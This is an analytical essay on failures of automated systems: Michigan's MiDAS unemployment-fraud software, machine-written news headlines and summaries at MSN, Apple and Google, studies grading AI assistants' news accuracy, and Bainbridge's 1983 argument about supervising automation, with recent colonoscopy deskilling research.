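Since August 2015, only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud findings. In February 2017, the agency settled the claimants' first federal lawsuit and announced the terms in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency agreed to send findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and hold off collecting money during appeals. The state later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

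These measures changed the rules as well as the decision-maker, which matters because staff had often made mistakes under the old rules. Even so, an advocate quoted in Metro Times said that many of the abusive standards continued, with people now applying them.

### Compensation, and a new computer

By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Bauserman and others also sued the state for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed their class action in 2019 but, according to Legal News, limited it to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

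Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the settlement covered about 3,000 people. The review had reversed 43,928 fraud findings, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, so most of those wrongly accused had no share in the settlement. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state had by then acknowledged that it failed to have a person double-check the computer. The judge remarked that "machines should not control our lives", which fairly describes how the accused experienced the system but leaves out the officials who wrote its rules.

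Cahoo's federal case achieved less. The district court found strong evidence that MiDAS denied people due process, but it refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because the faults and how much humans were involved varied from case to case. In June 2023 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims. The four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

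The agency kept using MiDAS for other work and later made mistakes in the opposite direction. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a state audit that found the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4 per cent of the time over 20 months, and may have missed the chance to impose another $840 million in penalties. The auditors said the agency had not programmed its fraud software correctly.

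In May 2025 a judge approved a separate $55 million settlement (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*). It covers more than 23,000 people who say the agency demanded repayment of pandemic benefits before dealing with their protests or appeals. The case concerns the timing of collection rather than automated fraud findings, but it resembles what happened to Bauserman ten years earlier.

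MiUI, the replacement for MiDAS, took over the agency's tax work in February 2026. The benefits side was due on 9 November, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michigan Sets Nov. 9 Launch for New Unemployment System* (2026). CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* reports that it opened after a week-long shutdown and that the agency promises faster claims and better fraud prevention. The CBS report doesn't describe what the new system does when a claimant fails to answer a question.

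## News headlines and summaries written by machines

Michigan's fraud software applied rules that officials had written, so a court could trace a wrong finding to a particular rule. A language model, a program that writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, has no such list of rules to inspect. Facebook's Trending program could choose a hoax only if someone else had already written it. When a company uses a language model to write headlines or summaries, the model itself can produce a false statement and attach it to an accurate report and to the name of a publisher that readers trust.

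The largest body of evidence is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The study didn't include answers written by people, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

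### How a true report becomes a false headline

A headline program takes an article, or several alerts, and generates a shorter, fluent text in the style of the headlines it was trained on. It doesn't check whether that text is true, whereas an editor who doubts a report of a man's death can call the police. Developers can add a step that compares the headline with the article, but it can't catch mistakes already in the article.

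Shortening text is risky because dropping one word can reverse the meaning, as when "Minister denies plan to close hospital" becomes "Minister plans to close hospital". Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* gives an example from the blogger's phone, where Apple's software described an anti-vaccine lawyer, who was helping to pick health officials, as a "vaccine lawyer". When a program combines several texts, it may also join a name from one story to an event from another.

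Models also tend to fill gaps in their information with guesses. The EBU and BBC cite OpenAI researchers who blame this partly on training and tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than "I don't know". If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and "I don't know" would score higher.

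False attribution, which means crediting a source with something it didn't publish, is a different fault from factual error. A summary can state a fact correctly but cite an article that doesn't contain it, or it can accurately repeat a newspaper's mistake. The most damaging summaries attribute a false statement to a publisher that got the story right. Readers believe the statement because they trust the publisher, whose editors never saw it and can't withdraw it.

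### MSN after the editors left

Microsoft's news site, MSN, mostly republishes other organisations' articles. In 2020 Microsoft dismissed dozens of its journalists and replaced them with software, according to The Verge's *Microsoft's AI journalists confuse mixed-race Little Mix singers on MSN homepage*. In early June, while some of the staff were still working out their notice, the software picked a story about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism and illustrated it with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, the other mixed-race member of her band, Little Mix. The Irish Times' *Microsoft's robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers* describes the mistake as the plan backfiring.

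Microsoft replaced the picture. It said that a feature it was testing had picked another photograph from the original article's page and put it with the headline. If so, the program didn't use face recognition or check that the picture matched the name, which an editor would normally do before publishing a story about one member of a group.

The remaining staff then had to keep news of the mistake off MSN. Taipei Times (2020), which carried the Guardian's report, says they couldn't stop the software from selecting stories from other sites. They were told to watch for the Guardian's article and delete it if the software published it. Managers warned them that the software might then try to publish it again. They had already deleted other coverage of the photograph. On 9 June a Guardian reporter, quoted by The Hill, wrote that MSN had copied the article and that staff had deleted it.

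These editors could undo the software's choices but not prevent them, so a mistake reached readers before anyone could act. The software's choice of this story was reasonable, since the story was true and of obvious interest to MSN's readers. Deleting it protected Microsoft's reputation but deprived those readers of relevant news.

In August 2023 MSN published a travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as the city's third-best attraction and suggested arriving on an empty stomach. iPhone in Canada's *Microsoft's AI Mistakenly Recommends Ottawa Food Bank as Tourist Spot* (2023) notes that it ranked just below the National War Memorial and above a hockey game. Rachael Wilson of the food bank called the advice insulting to the people who depend on it. She guessed that a program had detected how often the food bank's name was coming up, since hunger in the city was at a record level. CTV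 News' *Microsoft removes article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa* points out that the byline, "Microsoft Travel", didn't tell readers whether a person had written the guide.

Microsoft first said it was investigating how the guide had got through its review process. It later told MobileSyrup that the cause was "human error" and that the guide came from "algorithmic techniques with human review, not a large language model or AI system". By this account, a person reviewed the guide and approved it. Microsoft didn't say how long reviewers had for each article or what they had to check, so the reviewer may have been careless or may have had no time to read it. Either way, blaming the reviewer leaves out the program's mistake of suggesting a food bank to tourists.

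In September MSN carried an obituary of the former basketball player Brandon Hunter under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". The article came from another site and read as if software had rewritten an existing obituary by swapping words for supposed synonyms. Microsoft hadn't written the article, but anyone at MSN who read the headline would have stopped it from running.

The following month Microsoft's software added a poll to a Guardian article about Lilie James, a young woman found dead at a school in Sydney. The poll asked readers to guess whether the cause was murder, accident or suicide. Some readers blamed the Guardian and its reporter. The newspaper's chief executive complained, and Microsoft switched off its automatic polls on news articles. The question itself was harmful, and so was its placement, because readers would assume that the Guardian had asked it. A fact-checker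 would have had nothing to correct, because the poll contained no false statement.

### Apple's summaries of BBC alerts

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, became available in Britain in December 2024. One feature groups several notifications from an app under a one-line summary. Within days it summarized BBC News alerts in a line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who had just been arrested over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, in New York, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

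The rest of the summary concerned Syria and South Korea, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*, so the software had put at least three stories into one line. Heise's *False information from Apple Intelligence* notes that the BBC's original headline isn't known. The software may have misread a single alert about Mangione and a shooting, or combined two. Readers could open the summary to see the individual alerts, but most people read notifications to decide whether to open anything.

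Even a very accurate program would make this kind of mistake regularly. If a publisher sends 20 alerts a day and the software distorts 1 per cent of them, a false headline appears under the publisher's name every five days on average. Because the software writes the summary on the reader's phone, the publisher may learn of the error only when somebody sends in a screenshot.

After more errors and another complaint from the BBC, Apple said in January 2025 that it would make clearer which notifications were summaries. Such a label helps with false attribution by showing readers that the BBC didn't write the summary, but the summary can still be wrong. Later that month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

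Apple's news summaries returned in the autumn of 2025 with iOS 26, a major update to the iPhone's software. Users had to choose whether to turn them on for news apps, and Apple warned that summarising could change a headline's meaning. Users who turn them on know the risk, but the warning is the same for every summary, so they can't use it to decide which ones to check. The BBC has no say in whether its readers turn the feature on.

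### Google's headlines in Discover

Google went further than Apple by replacing publishers' headlines. In late 2025 it began testing very short machine-written headlines in Discover, the feed of articles on its phone app. According to one, the price of the Steam Machine, a games console, had been revealed, but the article contained no price because the manufacturer hadn't given one. According to another, "BG3 players" were exploiting children. Only readers who recognised the abbreviation for the video game Baldur's Gate 3 could tell that the children were characters in it.

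Google first described the headlines as a small experiment, but in January 2026 it called them a feature and said they did well on user satisfaction. Satisfaction has the same weakness as clicks, since a reader who never opens the article may be happy with a false headline. An Apple summary appears above the original alerts, but a Discover reader would have to open the article to see the headline its editors wrote.

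### Journalists grade 2,709 answers

Assistants such as ChatGPT can make mistakes in more ways than a headline program, because they search for articles, choose among them and combine them into an answer. In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the organisers didn't pick them for difficulty. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

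In all, 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any commentary the assistant had added. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then checked every significant problem. The table shows the share of answers with significant problems, partly calculated from the study's published counts.

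| Significant problem | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Facts | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Quotations, in answers that had any | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Missing context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

In the study, 20 per cent of answers had significant errors in the facts, the quotations or both. The share with any fault, including minor problems, was 81 per cent.

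Gemini did worst overall, yet it had the smallest share of answers with significant factual errors. It did poorly because it linked to no specific article in 42 per cent of its answers, which the graders counted as a significant problem even if the answer was right. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant problem falls from 45 to about 34 per cent, and the share with sourcing problems falls from 31 to 18 per cent.

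Gemini also made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54 per cent of its answers, compared with at most 4 per cent for any other assistant. When asked about the Los Angeles fires, it listed causes "according to CBC News", the Canadian broadcaster, but none of the five sources it linked to was CBC. The researchers suspect that asking Gemini to use a broadcaster's reporting led to these false credits. Ordinary users rarely make that request, so they may see fewer false credits than the graders did.

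In 288 answers, or about 11 per cent, the journalists found a significant inaccuracy in how the assistant reported news it cited from their own organisation. In one answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after the convicted man, Peter Sullivan, was cleared. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's grader called the answer unfair to the police because it made them appear to have waited for the verdict.

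Other answers attributed views to broadcasters that they had never expressed. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to GPB he hadn't. Perplexity also gave two quotations about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, neither of which the BBC could find anywhere. Several assistants invented links to articles on broadcasters' websites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, worried that readers who followed such a link would think NRK had quietly removed a report on a controversial subject.

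Outdated information was one of the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, three assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. A human writer would probably have noticed the contradiction. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in an earlier BBC study.

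Publishers may lose trust because of these errors even when their own reports are right. In a BBC survey cited in the study, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise accurately.

### What the 45 per cent can and can't tell us

The study did not compare the assistants' answers with answers written by people. Journalists could have written short answers to the same 30 questions, and other journalists could have graded both sets without knowing which answers came from people. Some of the human answers would have lacked context or misquoted somebody. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organisations occasionally make such errors, and add that these organisations have ways of correcting them. Without a measured rate of human error, the study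 is good evidence that the assistants were unreliable, but not that replacing a human writer with one would add errors.

The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. They want tighter regulation of AI companies and more control over the use of their articles, and some Canadian participants were suing OpenAI. The shared definitions and the second round of checks make deliberate unfairness unlikely, but journalists may be strict when grading a machine's version of their own newsroom's work.

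In some ways the test favoured the assistants. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from reading their sites lifted the blocks. The organisers also had to settle the questions well in advance, which left out most stories that were changing by the hour. All 2,709 answers were to the same 30 questions, so a different set could have produced noticeably different results. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 9 per cent for a question about the 2026 World Cup to 48 per cent for "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

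The BBC's own results suggest that the assistants were improving. Between December 2024 and the summer of 2025, the share of answers to its questions with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, even though the first test had used paid versions of several assistants. The slower-moving questions may explain some of the fall. The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be chance, given that there were 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

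The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* says Reuters asked the companies for comment. Reuters' own report used the companies' earlier statements instead. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to reduce invented answers. The companies did not dispute the findings in these statements.

### Repeats and new tests in 2026

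A Polish company that researches newspaper readership repeated the study on a smaller scale, with 60 questions each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports significant problems in 46 per cent of answers, sourcing problems in 27 per cent and inaccuracies in 19 per cent. These figures are almost identical to the international results, but the match on sourcing is misleading. The 27 per cent appears to be the average for ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, because Gemini gave no sources. The Polish figure would have been much higher if it had included missing sources as a fault, as the EBU and BBC did.

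The Polish test also covered subjects that the broadcasters had left out. Significant problems affected 33 per cent of answers on topics from national newspapers, 44 per cent on topics from local newspapers and 60 per cent on topics from specialist magazines, such as health and gardening. The samples were small, but if the pattern is real, assistants do worst on subjects where the fewest other articles are available to correct their errors.

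The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated its study by summer 2026. In July it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Meanwhile, the share of people using chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's international survey had risen from 7 to 10 per cent in a year. In Britain it was one in five by September, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom reported in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

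Newer assistants still present old facts as current. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, their answers were generally right but could change from one day to the next. On 15 September the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, about two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him.

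Gemini made a subtler mistake when Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and gave 12,210 as the answer. The subtraction is right, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. No official source had published the figure of 12,210, so a reader could not have checked it by looking it up.

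Tests before the American midterm elections produced very different error rates. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May. The rate was nearly 40 per cent in the company's later test of eight chatbots, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors*. A study of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in only 5.1 per cent of answers in October, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

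The two groups used different questions and graders, and the length of the answers may also matter. If a writer has a 4 per cent chance of getting each statement wrong, and the errors are independent, about 34 per cent of the writer's ten-statement answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.96¹⁰), compared with 4 per cent of one-statement answers. A count of faulty answers therefore can't be compared with a newspaper's error rate unless the texts are about equally long.

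The nonprofit's researchers found that, when asked how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had used its API, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said a separate comparison with the ordinary website had given similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them.

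Forum AI also found hundreds of cases where chatbots attributed words to candidates, officials and observers who hadn't said them. A voter might doubt a chatbot's opinion of a candidate but accept a quotation, because quotation marks normally mean somebody has a record of the words.

One test did include a baseline, but it compared chatbots with search engines, not human writers. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time and exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the search results.

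Chatbots can handle false claims well partly because fact-checkers have already published corrections for them to find. In late October 2026, a video, probably altered with AI, falsely accused the Texas politician James Talarico of sexual misconduct. In NewsGuard's first test, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation. Once fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the same tools cited them. Microsoft explained that reliable information had been scarce when NewsGuard first asked.

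## Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the people left to supervise

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why it is hard to keep a person watching the machine, the natural remedy after failures like those at MSN and in Michigan. Her five-page paper is about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft flight decks.

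In 1979, investigators found that operators' errors had contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch (2017), a former accident investigator, recalls in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that managers, designers and regulators then called for removing operators from such systems to eliminate human error. In 1983, Bainbridge argued that this would not work.

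Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". For example, a company that automates to depend less on its operators may end up depending on them more. She defined a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". Her paradox was that automation takes operators out of on-line control, meaning they no longer run the process by hand, but gives them a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

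### What designers leave to the operator

Bainbridge argued that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, even though designers may want to remove operators because they consider them unreliable and inefficient. She gave no figures. People who had collected them were reluctant to publish, because some kinds of error are easier to report than others and experts may disagree about where an error began. In Michigan, for instance, an examiner who followed a faulty decision tree could be blamed for a mistake that officials had built into the tree.

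Designers also leave operators whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to the support operators need. The remaining work is to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to call someone more experienced or take over.

### Skill, knowledge and the running picture

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the output swinging around the target. People do the same with an unfamiliar shower, turning the tap too far while the water is still cold, then too far back when it scalds them. The skill is largely knowing how far to turn and how long to wait. People lose that judgement when they don't use it, so an expert who has only watched for years may be no better than a beginner.

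This matters most in an emergency. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. An operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether a dial is swinging because of a fault in the plant or because of their own last correction.

Knowledge also fades without use. Operators must understand the process well enough to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. They build this understanding by acting and seeing what happens. People recall quickly only what they use often, so classroom teaching without practice doesn't last. The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

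Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Someone running a plant by hand remembers their earlier predictions and decisions and can use them to decide what to do next. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time.

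Strauch illustrates the problem with an accident on the cruise ship Crown Princess. Two captains had set the automatic navigation system for sea conditions that didn't match the real ones, and the ship began to wander. When alarms indicated that the ship had reached its turning limit, they raised the limit. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. As the turns grew sharper, he switched to manual steering, as operators are taught to do, but his corrections made the swings worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

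Strauch sees this as the swinging that Bainbridge predicted, but he gives no evidence that the mate's steering skill had declined. The mate didn't know about the captains' settings, so the case is better evidence that the running picture matters than that skills decay.

### Watching for rare events

If operators only watch, and call a supervisor when something looks wrong, the supervisor may be out of practice too, and watching is itself difficult. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance, beginning with Mackworth's in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect problems instead, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Companies sometimes make operators keep a log so that they have to look at the instruments,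 but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in companies installing an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and take more factors into account, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

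The job also affects morale. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Supervising a machine is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives people no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it requires.

### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge suggested several remedies, most of which had drawbacks. Alarms, for example, are essential when somebody has to notice a rare event quickly, but too many flashing lights confuse people. In 2010 an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in a control room hundreds of miles away in Edmonton. According to Strauch, the operators misread the alarms for over 17 hours, thinking a harmless gap in the flow had caused them. They restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the break. Supervisors they called in agreed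 with the wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons escaped, and the cleanup cost over $1 billion.

She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that corrects for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to manage. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, then disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco. The German news home page described earlier also hid a failure, looking normal for the six days in which its algorithm used out-of-date reader data.

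Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by running the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or by practising on simulators if that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence when the instructions were inadequate.

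Employers don't always let operators practice manual control. In 2013 a Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco after its pilots failed to notice that the automatic throttle had stopped controlling their speed. Strauch reports that their airline required them to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, because it avoids the need for a skilled rescue. This doesn't work for an aircraft in flight. If a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the process.

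The computer could also work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. An operator who disagrees with a decision can then trace where the disagreement begins. But Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer advice made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

### Why the best systems may need the most training

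Automation can reduce accidents overall even when it erodes the operator's skill. Suppose a plant's automatic system fails 50 times a year and a well-practised operator rescues it 90 per cent of the time, leaving five accidents. A better system fails only four times a year, but its operator is out of practice and rescues it half the time, leaving two accidents. Even if the second operator never succeeded, there would be four accidents instead of five.

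The history of aviation is consistent with this. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major air accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When Strauch's paper appeared in 2017, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet crash had been at San Francisco four years earlier. Strauch attributes the improvement to better procedures, oversight, training and equipment, including systems that warn pilots when they are heading for a mountain. So the paradox of automation is mainly about the remaining failures, which are rarer but happen to people who are less ready for them.

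Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, even though training looks least necessary for them. An operator who deals with two faults a week gets about a hundred practice sessions a year on the job. If the system improves until it fails once in five years, the employer has to provide all the practice. Strauch adds that training brings in no revenue, so companies have little reason to pay for more than regulators require.

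### The Polish colonoscopy study

Bainbridge presented little data on how quickly experts lose skill, and the most discussed test of the idea is a recent medical study. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had got used to this help performed without it.

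Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) when working without it afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

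Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, who may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

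The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

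Even if the effect is real, disuse is an unlikely cause. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and in the second period they still did 47 per cent of the examinations without AI. That is far more hands-on practice than Bainbridge's remedy calls for. The researchers suggest that people who come to rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them. A habit of waiting for the machine's marks could develop in three months, and it would be closer to complacency than to lost skill.

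The study also makes AI's benefits harder to measure. With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. That is higher than the 22.4 per cent found without it in the same months but lower than the original 28.4 per cent, although the drop from the original rate could be chance. If exposure to AI does make doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares results with and without AI side by side will exaggerate how much the AI helps.

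*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a contested first signal and lists objections to it. For example, the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

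Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accepted the finding but disputed what it meant. They called it "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less what a tool does reliably and attend more to other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Bainbridge had cited a similar benefit in aviation, where pilots reported planning more in an emergency when the autopilot was flying. Van de Sande and colleagues thought reallocation became unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear, so they recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of work with and without it. But the Polish doctors already had plenty of practice without the AI. Budzyń and two of his coauthors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

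### Evidence from 2026

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

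| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the only statistically significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Another possibility is that experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI, because it didn't improve their results and some found its sounds disturbing. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss of skill.

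Two other colonoscopy studies offer evidence against deskilling. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the rest showed no significant change. However, ordinary learning during that time could have hidden some loss of skill. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

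Bainbridge had a separate worry about later generations. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. It adds "mis-skilling", in which they learn the machine's mistakes. Most recent experiments outside medicine are relevant to never-skilling, because they test people on unfamiliar tasks over a short time.

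In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with 12 fraction problems did better than a control group until the help stopped, then solved fewer problems and skipped more. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but they may have missed those who passed with the AI's answers. They designed a second experiment to address this flaw.

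*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. A third experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), found no reliable overall gain or loss once the help ended. People who had often explained their reasoning to the AI did better than those who never had help.

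In the logic-puzzle study, people's results with AI overstated how well they later did alone, and in the third experiment those who did best with AI tended to do worse without it. An employer who sees only the combined results of a person and a machine therefore can't tell whether the person could take over.

### How far the argument applies to editing

Editors have one important advantage over plant operators, which is that they usually have time to think. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and an editor who doubts a story can usually hold it for an hour while someone makes a phone call. Editors don't have to stabilise anything in seconds, and hardly any of their work depends on finely timed movements. News automation is also safer to shut down. Apple suspended its news summaries without endangering anyone, which an airline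 can't do with an autopilot at 41,000 feet. Editors are short of time mainly when they face a printing deadline or send a phone alert, which thousands of people may read before anyone can correct it.

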